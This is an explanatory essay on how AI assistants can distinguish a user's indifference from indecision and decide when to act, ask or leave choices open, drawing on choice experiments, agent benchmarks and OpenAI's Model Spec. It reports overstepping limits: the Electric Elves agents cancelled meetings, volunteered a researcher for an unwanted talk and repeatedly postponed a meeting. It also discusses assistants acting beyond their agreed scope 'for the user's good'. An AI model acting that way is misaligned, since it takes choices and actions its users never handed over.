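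Several participants thought about the people they would leave behind. One mother chose resuscitation in most scenarios, though she knew it was unlikely to work, because she wanted her children to know that they had tried. Another participant suggested that the AI could act as an independent assessor, so that those children wouldn't have to bear the weight of the decision.

A user who reserves the choice of the birthday present can make it next week, but a patient who may lose the capacity to decide has to decide in advance or rely on somebody else. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies got patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases, so relying on somebody else is risky even without AI. Deciding in advance is risky too, because preferences can change. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference during a single workshop, and a real patient's instructions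 may have to last for years.

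## How can indifference be told from indecision?

Someone who changes a stated preference within an afternoon, whether about medical treatment or a restaurant, may never have had a settled one. A user who replies "either is fine" to two restaurant suggestions may think they are equally good, in which case the assistant can pick one. Or the user may be undecided and have said it to end the conversation quickly. More time or information might help an undecided user but would be wasted on an indifferent one.

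### The small-improvement test

Suppose the assistant has found two restaurants for the birthday dinner. Carlo's is a noisy trattoria that the mother has loved for years, and the Lido is more stylish and has better food. Each would charge about $600 for the party. The user says either is fine, and then Carlo's offers $30 off.

A user who finds the two restaurants equally good should now want Carlo's. Philosophers know the reasoning as the *small-improvement argument*. Write A for Carlo's, B for the Lido and A⁺ for Carlo's with the discount:

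1. Carlo's and the Lido are equally good (A ~ B).
2. Carlo's with $30 off is better than Carlo's at full price (A⁺ ≻ A).
3. By transitivity, anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.
4. So Carlo's with $30 off is better than the Lido (A⁺ ≻ B).

If the user accepts step 2 but still doesn't favor Carlo's over the Lido, step 1 must be false. And if they didn't prefer either restaurant before the discount, they probably hadn't ranked them.

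This can happen when the user can't settle how much the mother's fondness for Carlo's should count against the food at the Lido. On one weighting, Carlo's is ahead by 10 points, and on another the Lido is. If $30 off at Carlo's is worth 2 points, Carlo's is now either 12 ahead or 8 behind, and the user is still stuck. At that rate, Carlo's would have to take more than $150 off to be ahead on both weightings. The improvement has to be small because if Carlo's halved the bill, nearly everyone would go there, including the people who had been undecided.

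Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tried the test on people recruited online. Some compared careers at two law firms, and others compared a career as a lawyer with one as an artist. The researchers then added two days of holiday to one option. Among people who had called the two firms neither better nor worse, 84.7% now preferred the firm with the extra holiday. Among those who had said the same about law and art, only 21.4% now preferred law, and the rest still favored neither. A second experiment gave a similar but weaker result. When one of two fitness clubs became slightly more attractive, 77.4% of the people who had favored neither chose it, but 60% of those torn between sport and an evening with friends still favored neither.

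Step 2 can fail as well. Messerli and Reuter asked whether a legal career with the extra holiday was better than one without it. Of the 33 people still torn between law and art, 13 didn't say the holiday made the legal career better, so their response to it can't show whether they were undecided. That leaves 20 of the original 42 who gave the full pattern. Similarly, an assistant can learn from an offer of free dessert only if it knows that the user likes dessert.

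People who give the full pattern needn't hold conflicting judgments about which option is *better*, though Messerli and Reuter describe them as violating transitivity. They can have no preference between A⁺ and B, or between B and A, and still prefer A⁺ to A, provided they haven't ranked B against the other two. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out in *Small amendment arguments* when such arguments reveal incomplete preferences, and conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

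### Recovering the difference from choices

An assistant often sees what people choose without hearing what they think of the options. Economists have the same difficulty. Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences fairly directly if we assume that people can rank every option, but that preferences are harder to infer without that assumption. Someone who chooses Carlo's on Monday and the Lido on Tuesday could be indifferent between them or undecided.

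Eliaz and Ok (2006) showed in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that we may still be able to tell indifference from indecision by looking at more choices. In one example, Mrs. Watson must choose one item for her two children to share. One child prefers y to z and z to x. The other prefers x to y and y to z. Both prefer y to z, so she would never take z when she could have y. But they disagree about x and y, and about x and z, so she might choose either item from each of those pairs. If she were indifferent between x and each of the other items, she would also have to be indifferent between y and z, and she isn't.

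The *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a standard axiom of choice theory, rules out this behavior. If Mrs. Watson sometimes takes z when x is available, the axiom requires her to be willing to take z whenever it is on a menu from which she would take x. Yet when offered all three items, she would take x or y but never z. Eliaz and Ok use a weaker axiom, which requires her to be willing to take z only if she has shown that z is no worse than *each* of the items she would take. She has never chosen z over y, so her choices satisfy this axiom.

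This gives a definition of indifference that works even for people who haven't ranked everything. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, state it clearly. A person is indifferent between x and y if, for every third option z,

x ≻ z exactly when y ≻ z, and z ≻ x exactly when z ≻ y

If a person prefers neither x nor y to the other, but the two compare differently with some third option, the person is undecided. The small-improvement test is a special case in which the third option is x plus a few dollars. One such difference rules out indifference, but an assistant can never check every third option, so it can't fully establish indifference this way.

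Some people think indecision of this kind is irrational. A blog post, *A Madness to Her Method* (2010), objects that a series of swaps could leave someone like Mrs. Watson with an item she likes less than the one she started with. She might flip a coin to decide whether to trade y for x, flip again to decide whether to trade x for z, and end up with z, which she likes less than y. She can avoid this by remembering that she gave up y and refusing to settle for anything worse. But an assistant could easily put a user through the same swaps. Suppose it has booked Carlo's with the discount, and the user agrees to switch to the Lido because either is fine. The Lido then cancels, and the assistant rebooks Carlo's at full price. The user accepted each change but now pays $30 more for the same dinner. An assistant that treats "fine" as "equally good" should at least keep track of what the user has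 given up.

### Measuring indecision with money

Someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to pay for time to choose. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) used this idea in *Are preferences complete?*, an experiment in which people chose between lotteries and sure amounts of money and could postpone a choice to a later session at a small cost. Enough people paid to postpone for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

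People can also pay to wait because they value flexibility, as Kreps's diner does. This is a serious objection to treating such payments as evidence of incomplete preferences. It matters less to an assistant, because a user who pays to keep a choice open has given it a good reason not to make that choice yet.

Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, gave people separate ways to express indifference and indecision. The 282 participants saw 50 menus made up of pairs of £10 gift cards and could select as many options as they liked from each. Some could also click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random for each person. Anyone who had selected everything on it got a random item and their full cash payment. Anyone who had put off choosing had to choose then and lost a little of the cash, having received no new information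 about the cards in the meantime.

Gerasimou then looked for the kind of preferences that best explained each person's choices. About 35% of participants fitted the standard model, in which a person ranks every option, possibly with ties, and 21% fitted models in which some options remain unranked. The other 44% fitted none of these models well. Among the people whose choices the models did explain, 72% were indifferent between at least two options, so real indifference was common too. Gerasimou points out that a policy maker can go ahead if people are indifferent, but that it may be better to wait and inform them if they are undecided.

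Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, in effect ran a series of small-improvement tests. An earlier version, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), describes the design in detail. Participants could bet on either of two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen color came out. They didn't know the mix in Urn B, which stayed the same throughout. Urn A went from 100 winning balls to none over 21 decisions, losing five each time. Participants could also click "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a random device.

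Someone who ranks all the bets should report being indifferent between Urn A and Urn B at most once, because if Urn A with 45 winning balls is exactly as good as Urn B, then Urn A with 50 must be better. But of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48% reported indifference at least twice, and more than 35% did so at least three times. These people seem to have been undecided, but they called themselves indifferent because the experiment gave them no other way to avoid choosing an urn. A user who says "either is fine" may also be undecided rather than indifferent.

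### Other explanations for the same pattern

A person might fail the small-improvement test because they can't perceive small differences. Suppose a user notices a difference in quality only when it exceeds 3 points. The Lido is worth 61, and a discount raises Carlo's from 60 to 62. The user can't feel Carlo's 1-point lead, even though they know that $570 is less than $600. They look undecided although every option has a definite value to them. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a standard model of this, which the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced in 1956.

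Mistakes can also look like indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine someone who chooses x over y 99 times in 100. The more natural reading is that this person prefers x and slipped once, but a test based only on whether they ever choose y could class them as indifferent.

Cettolin and Riedl checked for both problems by replacing Urn B, whose contents were unknown, with a sure €7.50. Everything else stayed the same, so careless or imprecise participants should still have clicked "I am indifferent" repeatedly, but 90% clicked it at most once. People apparently had no trouble noticing a difference of five balls when they knew what they were comparing Urn A with. Cettolin and Riedl also tested people's sensitivity to changes in probability, and only 3 of the 17 repeat clickers were insensitive enough to explain their answers. It is harder to rule out that some people enjoyed leaving the decision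 to chance.

People may also have a ranking without knowing what it is. A user might prefer the Lido, and would realize this if Carlo's were suddenly full. Messerli and Reuter doubt that this explains their results, because they find it implausible that most people would still not know their preference once an incentive had made one option better. Their reply works if people are only slightly unsure. But someone who thinks law could be much better or much worse for them than art won't learn which it is from an incentive of two days of holiday.

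This explanation is hard to tell apart from real indecision, and the difference could matter for some choices. A user with a hidden ranking needs help discovering it, while on Chang's view a user without one may sometimes have to create a preference by choosing. For a restaurant booking, though, the advice is similar, because neither user has said the restaurants are equally good and both might benefit from another look at them.

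### Signs an assistant can observe

An assistant can't ask its user to make 21 decisions about urns, but something like the test happens naturally when an offer changes. Suppose the assistant writes, "Carlo's has just offered $30 off." A user who replies "Great, go with them" was probably indifferent, while one who replies "That's nice of them, let me think" probably wasn't. The user doesn't feel interrogated, because the assistant has only passed on useful news. The assistant should never invent an offer to see how the user reacts.

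Other behavior can point the same way, although each sign has ordinary explanations as well:

| What the user does | Why it suggests indecision | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Postpones, even though a discount is about to expire | Someone who would accept either option has no reason to give up the money | They are busy, or forgot |
| Asks for more information about both options | More facts are useless to someone who already regards the options as equal | They are checking a requirement, such as step-free access |
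| Rejects a default without naming an alternative | An indifferent user would normally accept the default | They dislike that option, or dislike having it chosen for them |
| Takes unusually long over a simple choice | Slower participants in Gerasimou's experiment also chose less consistently | They were making tea |

The signs are more convincing together. If a user lets a discount expire, then asks which restaurant has better parking, then writes "hmm, maybe not Carlo's", they are very unlikely to be indifferent.

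Gerasimou suggests that shops could learn from similar behavior. One customer orders several products each time and returns all but one, while another often looks through the options and buys nothing. The second customer may be undecided or may have disliked everything. An assistant could tell which by noticing whether the user keeps coming back to the same two products.

Letting people put off a choice also helps. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people chose more consistently when they could defer than when they had to choose every time, and Gerasimou found the same when people could select several options. An assistant that demands an answer from an undecided user may therefore get one that reveals little about what the user wants. An offer such as "I can hold both tables until Thursday" makes waiting easy, so the user's answer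 will be more informative if they choose one anyway.

### Undecided users who don't want to decide

Even a perfect test for indecision wouldn't show whether users want to make the choice themselves. Someone torn between Carlo's and the Lido may want the assistant to settle it, like the students who handed over the harder choice of earphones. Many of the people who faced Cettolin and Riedl's urns let a random device decide.

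A user can also be indifferent and still want to choose. Suppose they like two necklaces equally and would take whichever was $5 cheaper. They pass the small-improvement test, but they may want to choose the necklace themselves so that they can tell their mother they did. An assistant therefore can't conclude from the test alone that it can order either one.

The test is most useful when the user has handed over a choice by saying they didn't mind. If "either is fine" meant that the restaurants were equally good, the assistant can book one. If the user instead ignores the discount and asks about parking, the assistant has reason to doubt that they meant to hand over the choice.

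### Do language models treat "no preference" as a preference to guess?

An assistant also has to distinguish stated indifference from a preference the user hasn't mentioned. If a user hasn't mentioned what color of phone case they like, it may be reasonable to guess from what else they have said, but there is no preference to guess if they have said they don't have one.

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (September 2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues reported that language models often fail to make this distinction in their choices. They asked models to play a user with a given attitude to risk and choose between, for example, a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. The description of the user either didn't mention color, stated a color preference, or said that the user had no consistent leaning. The researchers then switched the user from liking risk to avoiding it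 and measured how much the choice of color changed.

With two options, Ren and colleagues measure the change in the probability of choosing one of them. If a model chooses tangerine 70% of the time for the risk lover and 40% of the time for the risk avoider, the shift is 0.30. They counted any shift above 0.15 as a failure. A model that always chooses tangerine for both has a shift of 0, so a model can pass without choosing each color half the time.

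Ren and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 477 artificial scenarios. When the description stated a color preference, the models failed in at most 3.6% of scenarios. When it stated that the user had none, they failed in 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*. The models also tended to make the same guess whether the description left color out or stated that the user was neutral. When both versions produced a large shift, the shifts went in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases.

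The models had usually noticed the statement of neutrality. On a separate set of 160 questions, the researchers asked each model what the description said about the user's preference. In 515 of 800 evaluations, the model reported it correctly at least 90% of the time and still shifted its choices. So asking an assistant "Does the user care about the color?" is a poor check on whether it will act accordingly.

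Ren and colleagues traced most of the problem to the moment when a model compares the options. The model then rereads the description of the user's attitude to risk, which biases it toward one color. A stated preference for muted colors outweighs this bias, but a statement of neutrality has almost no effect in either direction. When the researchers blocked this rereading, the unwanted shifts fell by 72.1% to 87.8%. However, the block also badly weakened choices that *should* depend on attitude to risk, so it isn't a practical fix.

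The mistake is harmless in the phone case, since a user who truly doesn't care about color loses nothing if the assistant chooses tangerine because they like skydiving. The mistake can do harm when an irrelevant detail affects a choice the user does care about. In one test, the models chose between two investment funds with color-labeled brochures for a user with no color preference. Switching from a risk-avoiding user to a risk-loving one raised the probability of choosing the more volatile fund by 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, but by only 69.5 points when it had the muted one. Three of the five models accounted for the difference.

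The study has limits as evidence about assistants. The models were imitating users, and most were fairly small and are now much weaker than the leading ones. The descriptions also never said that a user was undecided, so the results don't show whether models can tell indecision from indifference.

### Preferences that appear during the conversation

"Either is fine" can also be true when the user says it and false a minute later. Suppose the assistant mentions that the Lido has a garden where the children could play. The user hadn't thought about the children, and now prefers the Lido. No test of the user's earlier preferences could have revealed this, because the user had none about gardens.

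*ACCORD*, a benchmark from August 2026, covers four kinds of preference that an agent has to handle: these *triggered preferences*, requirements the user didn't mention, preferences on which the user is flexible, and wishes that nothing available can satisfy. Agents shopped or booked trips for simulated users in 200 scenarios. In one example, a user looking for running shoes doesn't know about carbon-fiber plates until the agent mentions a shoe that has them, and then wants them. A general question such as "Is there anything else you'd like?" doesn't reveal the preference, so the agent has to mention the feature.

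Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, scored 0.804 out of 1 on unmentioned requirements in the shopping scenarios but only 0.226 on triggered preferences. The gap was smaller in the travel scenarios, where it scored 0.884 and 0.651. The researchers also told the models to consider at each step whether they were uncertain about the user's preferences. This barely changed Claude's triggered scores, although GPT-5.1's rose from 0.178 to 0.297 in the shopping scenarios. The models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better. But the instruction is inherently limited, because an agent considering what the user wants may never think of a detail such as carbon-fiber plates.

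The simulated users are also more decisive than real people. Their instructions contain the triggered preference from the start and tell them to reveal it when the agent mentions the right feature. A real runner who hears about the plates might be indifferent or want time to think. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent mentions the feature or happens to buy a product that has it, not whether it can tell that a person is still forming a preference.

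An assistant suggesting two restaurants should mention the differences that might matter before relying on a user's "either is fine". One line is enough, such as "Carlo's is livelier, and the Lido has a garden". A user who still says that either is fine has given much better evidence of indifference than one who saw only the two names.

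## What should an assistant do when it cannot tell?

An assistant can read the wording carefully, consider what most people would want, and watch how the user reacts to a discount, and still not know whether a choice is its to make. It could ask, but questions take up time that the assistant is meant to save. So it needs a way to judge when a question is worth the user's time, and something better than a guess when it isn't.

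### An illustrative rule

Suppose an assistant could put numbers on what might go wrong. It could then settle a gap only if

p_R × C_R + p_U × e × C_W < C_A

In this rule, p_R is the chance that the user has reserved the choice, p_U is the chance that the user has an unstated preference, and e is the chance that the assistant guesses that preference wrong. C_R is the cost of taking over a reserved choice, C_W is the cost of a wrong guess, and C_A is the cost of asking. The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose asking costs 1, a wrong guess costs 10, and taking over a reserved choice costs 20. The 20 has to cover everything the user loses when someone else decides, including flexibility and the thoughtfulness a present is supposed to show.

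| | Which table | Which gift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the choice is reserved | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Expected cost of taking it over | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Expected cost of a wrong guess | 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2 | 0 or more |
| Total | 0.6 | At least 12 |
| Compared with 1 for asking | Settle it | Leave it to the user |

Many designs for deciding when to ask consider only missing information, so they keep the second term and drop the first. The difference between this rule and the full one grows as assistants get better at predicting users. If the assistant predicts the user perfectly, e is 0 and so is the second term. An assistant that considers only missing information then never asks, and it buys the necklace. Under the full rule, the gift still scores 12, and an assistant with perfect prediction settles a gap itself only when p_R is below C_A/C_R, which is 5% with these values.

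An assistant that could perfectly predict what a user would choose might also predict whether the user wants to make the choice. It would then not need to ask who decides, because p_R, the probability that the user reserves the choice, would be either 0 or 1. If p_R were 1, the assistant should still leave the choice to the user.

### When every guess points to the same option

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains more precisely when missing information matters. An agent is helping a group choose an apartment but doesn't know how the group would rank two of its preferences. The agent should ask if the answer would change which apartment is best, and otherwise has no reason to. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commuting limit, learning more about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose relaxing one of the limits.

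They define the acceptable actions as the overlap between what the user would accept under each possible preference:

R = ⋂ Γ(p), taken over every preference p that fits what the agent knows

When an agent is unsure of a user's full preferences, it can check whether some action would be right under every set of preferences the user might have. If there is such an action, the agent takes it. If each possible set of preferences has a right action but no action is right under all of them, the agent asks the user.

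The resulting test has 4,320 problems, in pairs that leave the same kind of thing open but differ in whether the agent needs to do anything about it. GPT-6-Astra chose the right type of response in 92.57% of problems and got both problems right in 85.56% of pairs. Nearly all its mistakes (303 of 321) were on problems where it should have just acted, as were most of Claude-5-Sonnet's (468 of 551). Some of these mistakes came from how the prompts described the answer. On another set of pairs, GPT-6-Astra's score rose from 76.67% to 98.33% when the prompt stated what each response had to contain.

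This test and the illustrative rule give the same answer for the table but different answers for the gift. Suppose the user might care most about how long a present lasts or about how personal it is, and the necklace is the best option either way. The necklace is then in R, so under this test the agent should act. That is reasonable in Li and colleagues' problems, where somebody has already given the agent the job of choosing, but the birthday user only asked for ideas.

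The test can handle the gift if we include who decides among the things the agent doesn't know. A user who wants to hand over the choice would accept a necklace, while one who wants to keep it would accept a list of ideas but not a purchase. The first user would probably accept the list too, if a little reluctantly, so offering a list works in both cases. An assistant that can't tell who is meant to decide should look for an action like this before it asks.

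The third case, where nothing meets all the requirements, is also harder in ordinary life because the user may not specify, as the benchmark does, which limits the agent may relax and the penalty for each change. If no Italian restaurant can seat twelve people cheaply on the 14th, the user has to change the cuisine, the price or the date, or invite fewer people. The user may care little about the cuisine but a lot about who comes. The assistant should set out the possible changes, because choosing which requirement to drop may be another reserved choice.

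### How wrong can the numbers be?

A small change in the estimate would reverse the decision about the table. If the chance that the user has reserved it is 5% instead of 2%, the total rises to 1.2 and the assistant should ask. Nobody can estimate that chance for a stranger to within three percentage points. The decision about the gift is much less sensitive to error. The chance that it is reserved could fall from 60% to 6%, and the assistant should still leave it to the user.

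Mistakes near the threshold do little harm. At 5%, the average loss from settling the table is 1.2 and the loss from asking is 1, so an assistant that settles it does worse by 0.2. An assistant that mistakes the gift for a choice like the table does worse by at least 11. The assistant doesn't need very accurate probabilities, but it does need to tell a 60% chance from a 2% one.

It is harder to estimate how much a user loses when the assistant makes a choice they wanted to make, and how much a question bothers them. Using a loss of 20 for both choices was a simplification, since a user who wanted to choose the table loses much less than one who wanted to choose the present. With a loss of 2, the table's total falls to 0.24. The burden of a question also varies. A question that interrupts a meeting is more disruptive than one the user reads on the train, and the eleventh question of the day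 is more tiresome than the first.

Combining questions in one message can lead the assistant to ask too many. If it is already writing to the user about the gift, the burden of an extra line about the table might be only 0.2. That is less than 0.6, so under the rule the assistant should now ask. The same reasoning would justify adding questions about the napkins, the envelope and the parking, until the user skims the message and misses the question about the gift. The assistant therefore has to count the attention an extra question takes from the others as part of its burden.

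An assistant that tries to learn these numbers from experience will also get biased evidence. If it makes a choice and hears nothing, the user may be content, may not have noticed, or may have decided not to complain. An assistant that counts all three as success will gradually conclude that its user reserves almost nothing. It gets clearer evidence when the user objects or when it asks the user directly.

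Some people will dislike weighing a person's right to decide against a few seconds of their time. The court in *Mohr v. Williams* didn't let a good result make up for missing consent. Under the rule, an assistant also needs consent when a user has plainly said "let me choose", because p_R is close to 1 and the burden of an ordinary question is nowhere near 20. The weighing matters when the user hasn't said who should choose. Any assistant that doesn't ask about everything will then occasionally make a choice the user wanted to keep, and the most it can do is make such mistakes rare where they would do harm.

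### Ways to leave a choice open

An assistant can use the rule to decide when to leave a choice alone, but asking the user directly isn't always the best way to do that, especially when the user has no answer yet.

| Response | For the birthday gift | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Options without a pick | Send three quite different ideas, with prices and order-by dates | The user wanted it handled and now has homework |
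| A marked placeholder | Write "gift, still to be chosen" in the plan | The user forgets, and the shops close |
| A reversible, disclosed default | Put a necklace on hold until Thursday and tell the user | The user drifts into buying the necklace |
| Everything that doesn't depend on it | Book the restaurant and order the card | One of those steps turns out to depend on the gift after all |

The last response dates back to AI planning programs of the 1970s, which began to leave the order of two steps open unless one depended on the other. Weld (1994) explains the approach in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*. A *least-commitment* planner fixes a detail only when another part of the plan requires it, so it has less to undo if the world changes.

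For the birthday, the assistant would work out which steps depend on the gift. Engraving and wrapping do, but the restaurant and the card mostly don't, so it can go ahead with those. It can also work backward from the dinner. If engraving takes four days and delivery three, the user has to choose an engraved necklace by the 7th, while a voucher could wait until the 13th. Telling the user "You have until the 7th if you want something engraved" helps them if they haven't decided, without pushing them much toward the necklace.

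The steps of a task usually affect one another more than they appear to. Booking dinner on the 14th, for example, rules out a seaside cottage that is free only from the 13th to the 15th. When a user reserves one choice and delegates "everything else", the assistant should check whether any of the delegated steps would remove an option the user might still want before it finishes them.

A default needs to be easy to undo. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant should prefer steps it can reverse itself over steps the user would have to reverse. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional email. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the email instead of deleting it.

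By that standard, putting a necklace on hold is much better than buying it with a free return label, because the hold expires if nobody does anything.

### How a default steers the decision

Even a default that the user can undo in one click may change what they end up with. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Those given a default could see the alternative and switch to it with almost no effort. Yet only 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, while 82% stayed donors when they had to opt out. Of those who had to choose with no default, 79% agreed.

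*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults with more than 73,000 participants in total. On average, making an option the default shifted decisions toward it by about 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for such a small change. The effects varied a lot, and a few studies found none. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

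An assistant's default is likely to have both advantages. The user knows the assistant has read years of their messages, so "I've put a necklace on hold" sounds like informed advice. Once the necklace is on hold, choosing anything else feels a little like giving it up.

Telling people about the default doesn't seem to solve this. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care, with an answer already selected. People still leaned toward that answer when the researchers told them it was a default and let them change it. So disclosure lets users correct a choice they notice they dislike, but it doesn't remove the default's influence.

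Asking users to confirm a choice can also influence what they choose. *Confirmation prompts can change subscription choices, but add checkout friction* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports research by Mrkva, Duncan, Sharif and Zuo on prompts that ask customers to confirm their first choice or switch. In one field experiment, the prompt raised the share of customers taking an annual plan by more than eight percentage points. In a separate retail test, a similar prompt reduced purchases of what people had first chosen. An assistant that asks "Are you sure about the necklace?" may therefore talk a user out of buying a necklace they wanted.

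An assistant can't remove its influence completely, but it can reduce it by asking whether the user has anything in mind before showing its own idea. It should also leave placeholders empty, because an entry like "Gift: necklace (to be confirmed)" works as a default. These precautions matter little for the table, because a user who has delegated a choice doesn't mind being steered.

### Levels of autonomy

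The best-known scale of how much a machine should decide, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the highest level, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

An assistant may need different amounts of freedom for different parts of a request. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) points out that the same system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. For the gift, an assistant could have nearly complete freedom to search the shops but very little freedom to make the decision. For the table, it could have complete freedom at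 every stage.

The scale also doesn't cover what the assistant should do when it asks and nobody answers. A veto period protects users only if they see the message in time, and someone on a plane may not. One of the first groups to use software assistants every day ran into this problem.

### The Electric Elves

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began running agents for members of their own group in a project called the Electric Elves. Each person's agent, called Friday, could reschedule meetings when its user was late, volunteer its user to give a talk, and order lunch. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe the project in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*.

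At first, each Friday learned from examples when to act alone and when to ask. If it asked and its user didn't reply in time, it went ahead with its own decision. Some of the results were embarrassing:

- Tambe's agent canceled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's agent canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the time for a reply ran out.
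- Another agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, which was no fun for the people waiting.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Scerri and his colleagues concluded that a single handover was too rigid. An agent that gives the decision to the user and waits may leave everyone else waiting in a meeting room, while one that takes the decision back after a fixed time may make a poor decision. They instead used *transfer-of-control strategies*, which plan a sequence of steps in advance. An agent might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, ask again, and only then decide. The agents chose among these strategies using *Markov decision processes*, a standard method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain.

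A simplified version shows how the reasoning works. Suppose the agent asks its user and will decide alone if it has no answer by time T. The user's decision is worth Q_H and the agent's is worth Q_A. Waiting until time t costs W(t). If f(t) describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment, and F(t) is the chance that they have answered by t, the strategy is worth

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + (1 − F(T)) [Q_A − W(T)]

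Differentiating this with respect to T shows that it is worth waiting a little longer as long as

h(T) × (Q_H − Q_A) > W′(T)

where h(T) = f(T)/(1 − F(T)) is the rate at which an answer is likely to arrive, given that none has come yet. W′(T) is the cost of each extra hour.

Suppose the user's choice of restaurant would be worth 4 more than the assistant's, and each hour of waiting loses 0.5 because restaurants are filling up. If the user answers at a rate of 0.25 an hour, waiting gains 1 an hour, so the assistant should wait. After the user goes to bed, the rate might drop to 0.02. Waiting then gains only 0.08 an hour, so the assistant should book somewhere. Better still, it could ask two restaurants to hold a table until noon. Waiting would then lose almost nothing, so even a slow reply would be worth waiting for. The Elves similarly postponed a meeting to give a user time to answer, though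 one of them apparently postponed too much.

The model has the same weakness as any rule based on missing information. In it, the user's involvement matters only through Q_H − Q_A, the difference in quality between the user's decision and the agent's. If the agent decides as well as the user, the difference is zero and the model gives no reason to wait. To protect a reserved choice, Q_H would have to include the value of having the user make it. The assistant would then wait much longer for an answer about the gift than for one about the restaurant. In case the deadline arrives without an answer, it would be safer for the user and the assistant to agree beforehand on what the assistant should do.

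### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* comes closest to a rule about who decides. It requires the assistant and the user to share a clear *scope of autonomy*: which goals the assistant may pursue, how much money, time and access it may use, and when it has to stop and check. The scope can be part of a product's design, or the assistant can propose one at the start of a task.

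In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London and says to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant lists what it plans to do. It will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, find a hotel near Canary Wharf for three nights, spend no more than $4,000, and finish within 24 hours. The user approves or corrects the list once and doesn't have to be asked about every taxi. This brings out unstated preferences efficiently. But the user never mentioned $4,000, and people may accept that limit just because it is the default.

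The assistant must then keep to the scope. OpenAI writes that "No exceptions apply", even when going further seems to be in the user's best interest. If the assistant would do much better with a wider scope, it has to ask for one. This rule would stop the assistant from buying the perfect necklace for a user who has had a terrible week, unless the scope already covered buying it.

An assistant that may exceed its limits for the user's own good has to judge that good correctly, and the user can't check its judgment in advance. A strict rule against exceeding them avoids this problem, but the assistant will sometimes miss a good opportunity while the user is asleep. The rule also helps only once somebody has decided what the limits are. The request "Arrange dinner for my mother's 70th. I'll also need gift ideas" doesn't specify who tells the restaurant about the birthday, and an assistant that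 read its scope very narrowly would keep asking trivial questions. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm everything may start confirming automatically.

OpenAI has since put more weight on judgment. In March 2026, it wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that models should weigh reversibility and the risk of bad surprises against finishing the task quickly and well. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broad skills, including respecting the limits of their autonomy. In October, the company reorganized the Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover.

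An assistant that is good at understanding intentions could easily start acting on its predictions. The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this directly in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The passage concerns users who might regret a choice on reflection, such as sending an angry email. The model may raise this concern and help the user think, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This restriction is the reason for the first term in the illustrative rule, and it fits the case of the half-chosen necklace almost exactly.

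Other changes affect how an assistant handles memory and side effects. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, compares the October version with the August one. According to the report, models must now distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. Side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies need explicit and specific permission. The section on controlling side effects also moved from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets this move but notes that it may make little practical difference.

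The report also describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 explains that OpenAI counts both simply ordering the cake and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little. The user had reserved some control over their later choices, and asking lets them use it.

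Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases. The lava cake may be one of these examples, since few people would defend either extreme. The case would be harder if the same user ordered a large chocolate cake for their mother's party. The old request probably doesn't apply, and asking about it would be annoying, but the words "don't let me order sweets" cover both cakes.

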